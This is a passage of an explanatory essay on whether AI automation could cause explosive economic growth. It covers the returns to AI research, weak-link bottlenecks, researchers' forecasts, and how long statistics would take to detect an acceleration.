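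This economy doesn't need full automation because, in its formula, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. The conclusion would change if some human work had no substitute. Automation also has to continue. In a 2017 model by Aghion and colleagues, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only for a while, and growth stays high only if machines keep taking over new tasks.

Research on AI could form a smaller loop of its own, since better AI software can help write the next version. Economists describe this loop with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains, more efficient software lets the same computers run more automated researchers, so gains in efficiency play the role that population growth played for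 human research. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each doubling of research effort then raises efficiency enough to more than double effort again, and it fades if r is below 1.

For example, suppose AI does all the research and twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1−1/r). If r is 1.5, the pace rises by 26%, and if r is 0.8, it falls by 16%. This is the hyperbolic rule again, with a scale exponent of 1 − 1/r.

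Ho and Whitfill's *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Ho and Whitfill add that the gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to start an intelligence explosion, though they are probably approaching that level.

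*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human judgement, computing power and data as other inputs that could slow the loop. If AI can run a thousand times as many research projects but has no more computers for experiments, most of the projects will have to wait. Even if AI research does speed up, world economic growth will speed up only once AI does a large part of the work outside the laboratory.

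### How much the slowest tasks hold back the rest

The main argument against very fast growth is that an economy needs many different things done, and the hardest to improve will limit the total. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links. How tightly they bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If machines did a group of tasks in unlimited amounts, and those tasks made up a share s of the economy's costs, output would be multiplied by

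(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies the formula to software, which is about 2% of the American economy, and to all work a person could do remotely on a computer, which is about a third.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain in output from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

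Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At that value, even if machines did 95% of all tasks in unlimited amounts, output would rise only about 3.6-fold. Further growth would depend on how quickly people got better at the remaining 5%, which might include looking after a confused patient at night or rewiring an old building.

They also simulated growth in an economy where machines gradually take over both production and research. In one version, machines improve as fast as they have in American private business as a whole, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do at the same tasks. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant, and by 2075 it is growing by 2.5% a year, compared with 2% today. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6%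 by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Weak links therefore delay an explosion in these simulations but don't always prevent one. The faster version looks too fast, since it starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate. The slower version relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". When they halved those estimates, the minimum amount by which machines must have improved faster than people in private business to fit the data fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

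*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this work with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. The disagreement is partly about how fast automation will advance. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much sooner than Jones does and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to how seriously each side takes the bottlenecks.

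Past inventions are the best evidence that weak links limit growth. American income per person kept growing at its usual pace through electricity, antibiotics, aeroplanes and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as observing that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. Rapid progress in one technology therefore doesn't guarantee faster growth. But those inventions left most research and most other work to people, so they didn't close the feedback loop from output to ideas. They are much weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly all of that work. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though he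 expects weak links to slow the acceleration.

### The odds that researchers give

Economists have usually considered explosive growth very unlikely. In the most recent survey of long-run growth that Davidson could find in 2021, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1%. The survey included twentieth-century growth figures but didn't mention the longer-run acceleration in growth or advanced AI, and the experts rated their expertise on the question at 6 out of 10. Their answers are therefore good evidence of what economists expected if twentieth-century trends continued, but not of what they thought AI could do.

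Estimates for the next decade are also low, though they differ by a factor of seven. Jones and Tonetti cite Acemoglu (2024), who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), who changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. Over ten years, these rates would raise productivity by about 1% and 7%.

Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. He set a minimum of 10% by multiplying a 30% chance that AI able to replace human workers arrives in time by a one-in-three chance that it then leads to explosive growth. AI has advanced quickly since 2021, so 30% now looks too low for the chance that such AI arrives in time. The chance that it then leads to explosive growth is harder to revise because it depends on regulation, raw materials, slow physical experiments and the time people need to adjust.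 He notes in favour of fast growth that large economies have grown by 10% a year while catching up, that people already manage businesses growing by 30%, and that only one country would have to remove the obstacles.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine objections to explosive growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* rejects the most extreme forecasts but predicts that AI will speed up science and technology considerably. Most participants in this debate expect AI to have some effect.

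### When 10% growth would be a break

Suppose world output grows by 10% in 2040 and keeps growing at that rate. Whether this would be a break depends on the growth rate one expected. The table gives the rate that each pattern implies for 2040, assuming output grows by a little over 3% a year until then.

| Pattern | World growth expected in 2040 | What 10% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 3% | A large jump in the growth rate |
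| Slowing population and research | 2.5% or less | A slightly larger jump |
| Hanson's plain sum | 4.7% | A new growth mode |
| Hanson's CES version | 6.3% | The industrial mode taking over early, or a new mode |
| Roodman's equation | About 10% | A return to the trend |

Roodman's equation predicts annual growth of 7% at the 2019 level of output and 10% once output is 1.9 times that level, which should happen around 2040. On that trend, growth of 3% in 2040 would be the anomaly. In Hanson's CES version, output grows by almost 12% a year once the industrial mode has fully taken over, so growth of 10% would require only a faster end to the current transition to that mode, not a new one.

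If AI let higher output generate more ideas, which in turn raised output, growth of 10% would break with the rates seen since 1900 but restore the rule that Kremer and Roodman think governed most of history. Davidson makes this point about his own forecast, which assumes a departure from the pattern of the past century but a continuation of the pattern of the past ten thousand years.

A single country growing at 10% would prove much less. China came close to that for years by adopting technology that richer countries already had, which the world as a whole cannot do.

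### How soon anyone could tell

World growth varies from year to year, so a small rise takes a long time to confirm. Suppose that yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, which roughly fits the range of −0.7% to 7.3% in Roodman's figures since 1950. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1.5/√n. A rise of Δ points equals two standard errors, the usual threshold, after (3/Δ)² years. Even then, the measured rise would fall below the threshold half the time. The last column gives the years needed for an 80% chance of crossing it.

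| Rise in growth (percentage points) | Years until it equals two standard errors | Years for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 18 | 37 |
| 1 | 9 | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | Under 1 | Under 1 |

A one-point rise would therefore take roughly a decade or two to confirm. A seven-point rise would be clear from the first year's figures, and a second year would rule out a brief rebound from a slump. The most pessimistic forecast for AI, 0.1 points a year, would take 900 years to confirm this way. A decade of data on total output wouldn't be enough to tell whether 0.1 or 0.7 is closer to the truth.

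These waits are too short if good years tend to follow good years, as Christiano thinks they do. They also depend on knowing in advance when the faster growth starts. A researcher who picks the date after seeing the figures needs a threshold of about three standard errors, as in Andrews's test. That raises the wait to detect a one-point rise in growth from nine years to 20.

A gradual return to the accelerating trend would be hard to notice. If growth started at 3.3% and followed the hyperbolic rule with a B of 0.55, it would reach only 4% after ten years and 5.2% after twenty. Average growth would take about 18 years to rise two standard errors above the old rate. For 75 years in the slower version of Jones and Tonetti's simulation, economies where machines eventually do everything look the same as economies where some tasks always need people. The first group ends in explosive growth and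 the second in growth of about 0.5% a year.

A new growth mode could begin with almost no warning in total output. For example, an automated sector might make up 0.1% of the world economy and double every year while everything else grows by 3%.

| Year | Automated sector's share of output | Addition to world growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 2.6 |
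| 6 | 5.1% | 4.9 |
| 7 | 9.4% | 9.2 |

Total growth would look ordinary for about five years, then quadruple over the next two. Christiano describes a similar path, in which automated production doubles every one or two years and adds 5 percentage points to growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy. In Hanson's more extreme example, a growth mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks first has a noticeable effect in 2041, when the growth rate is only 6% higher than the year before (about 4.2% instead of 4%, for example). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

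A transformation should therefore be visible in individual sectors before it has much effect on total output, as the industrial revolution was in British manufacturing. Davidson reports seven tests that the economist William Nordhaus applied to American data, looking for signs such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. Five showed no movement towards explosive growth, and the other two showed movement so slow that explosive growth would arrive only around 2100. But the data ended in 2014, before recent AI could have affected them, and a small sector could be growing very fast without being noticeable in broad figures for information technology.

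### What output figures get wrong or leave out

The International Monetary Fund expects growth to fall from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026. Growth varies so much that this fall isn't evidence of a slowdown, and neither figure suggests that an acceleration has begun. Both figures are consistent with steady growth, slowly declining growth, or the early years of hyperbolic growth that restarted from today's rate.

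Statisticians will also revise these numbers, because they publish their first estimates before all the data are in. The revisions can be as large as the effects researchers are looking for. Crafts and Harley's large revision of British growth came some twenty years after the earlier estimate and a century and a half after the events. National statistics are far better now, but revisions could still create or erase a measured one-point rise in growth.

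New and better products also make output hard to measure. Statisticians measure output by what people pay, so when expensive software becomes free, measured output can fall even though the software's users are better off. Statisticians try to adjust for quality, but a new product has no earlier price to compare with. Counting such gains, as De Long tried to do, would not necessarily make recent growth look like an acceleration, because the railway and the electric light also brought benefits that were not reflected in prices.

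Spending can mislead in the other direction, because building a new data centre adds to output whether or not the AI that runs there ever makes anyone more productive. Productivity figures are therefore a better guide, but statisticians calculate them from output figures, so they contain the same errors.

Some of AI's most valuable effects may barely show up in measured growth. Conversable Economist suggests that progress against cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth. If AI gave the average person several more decades of healthy life, income per person might hardly change. Roodman raises the possibility that AI systems may one day do the economic accounting and include the welfare of artificial minds, which could far outnumber people. Economists would then have to decide whether a jump in world output came from faster growth or from a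 new definition of output.
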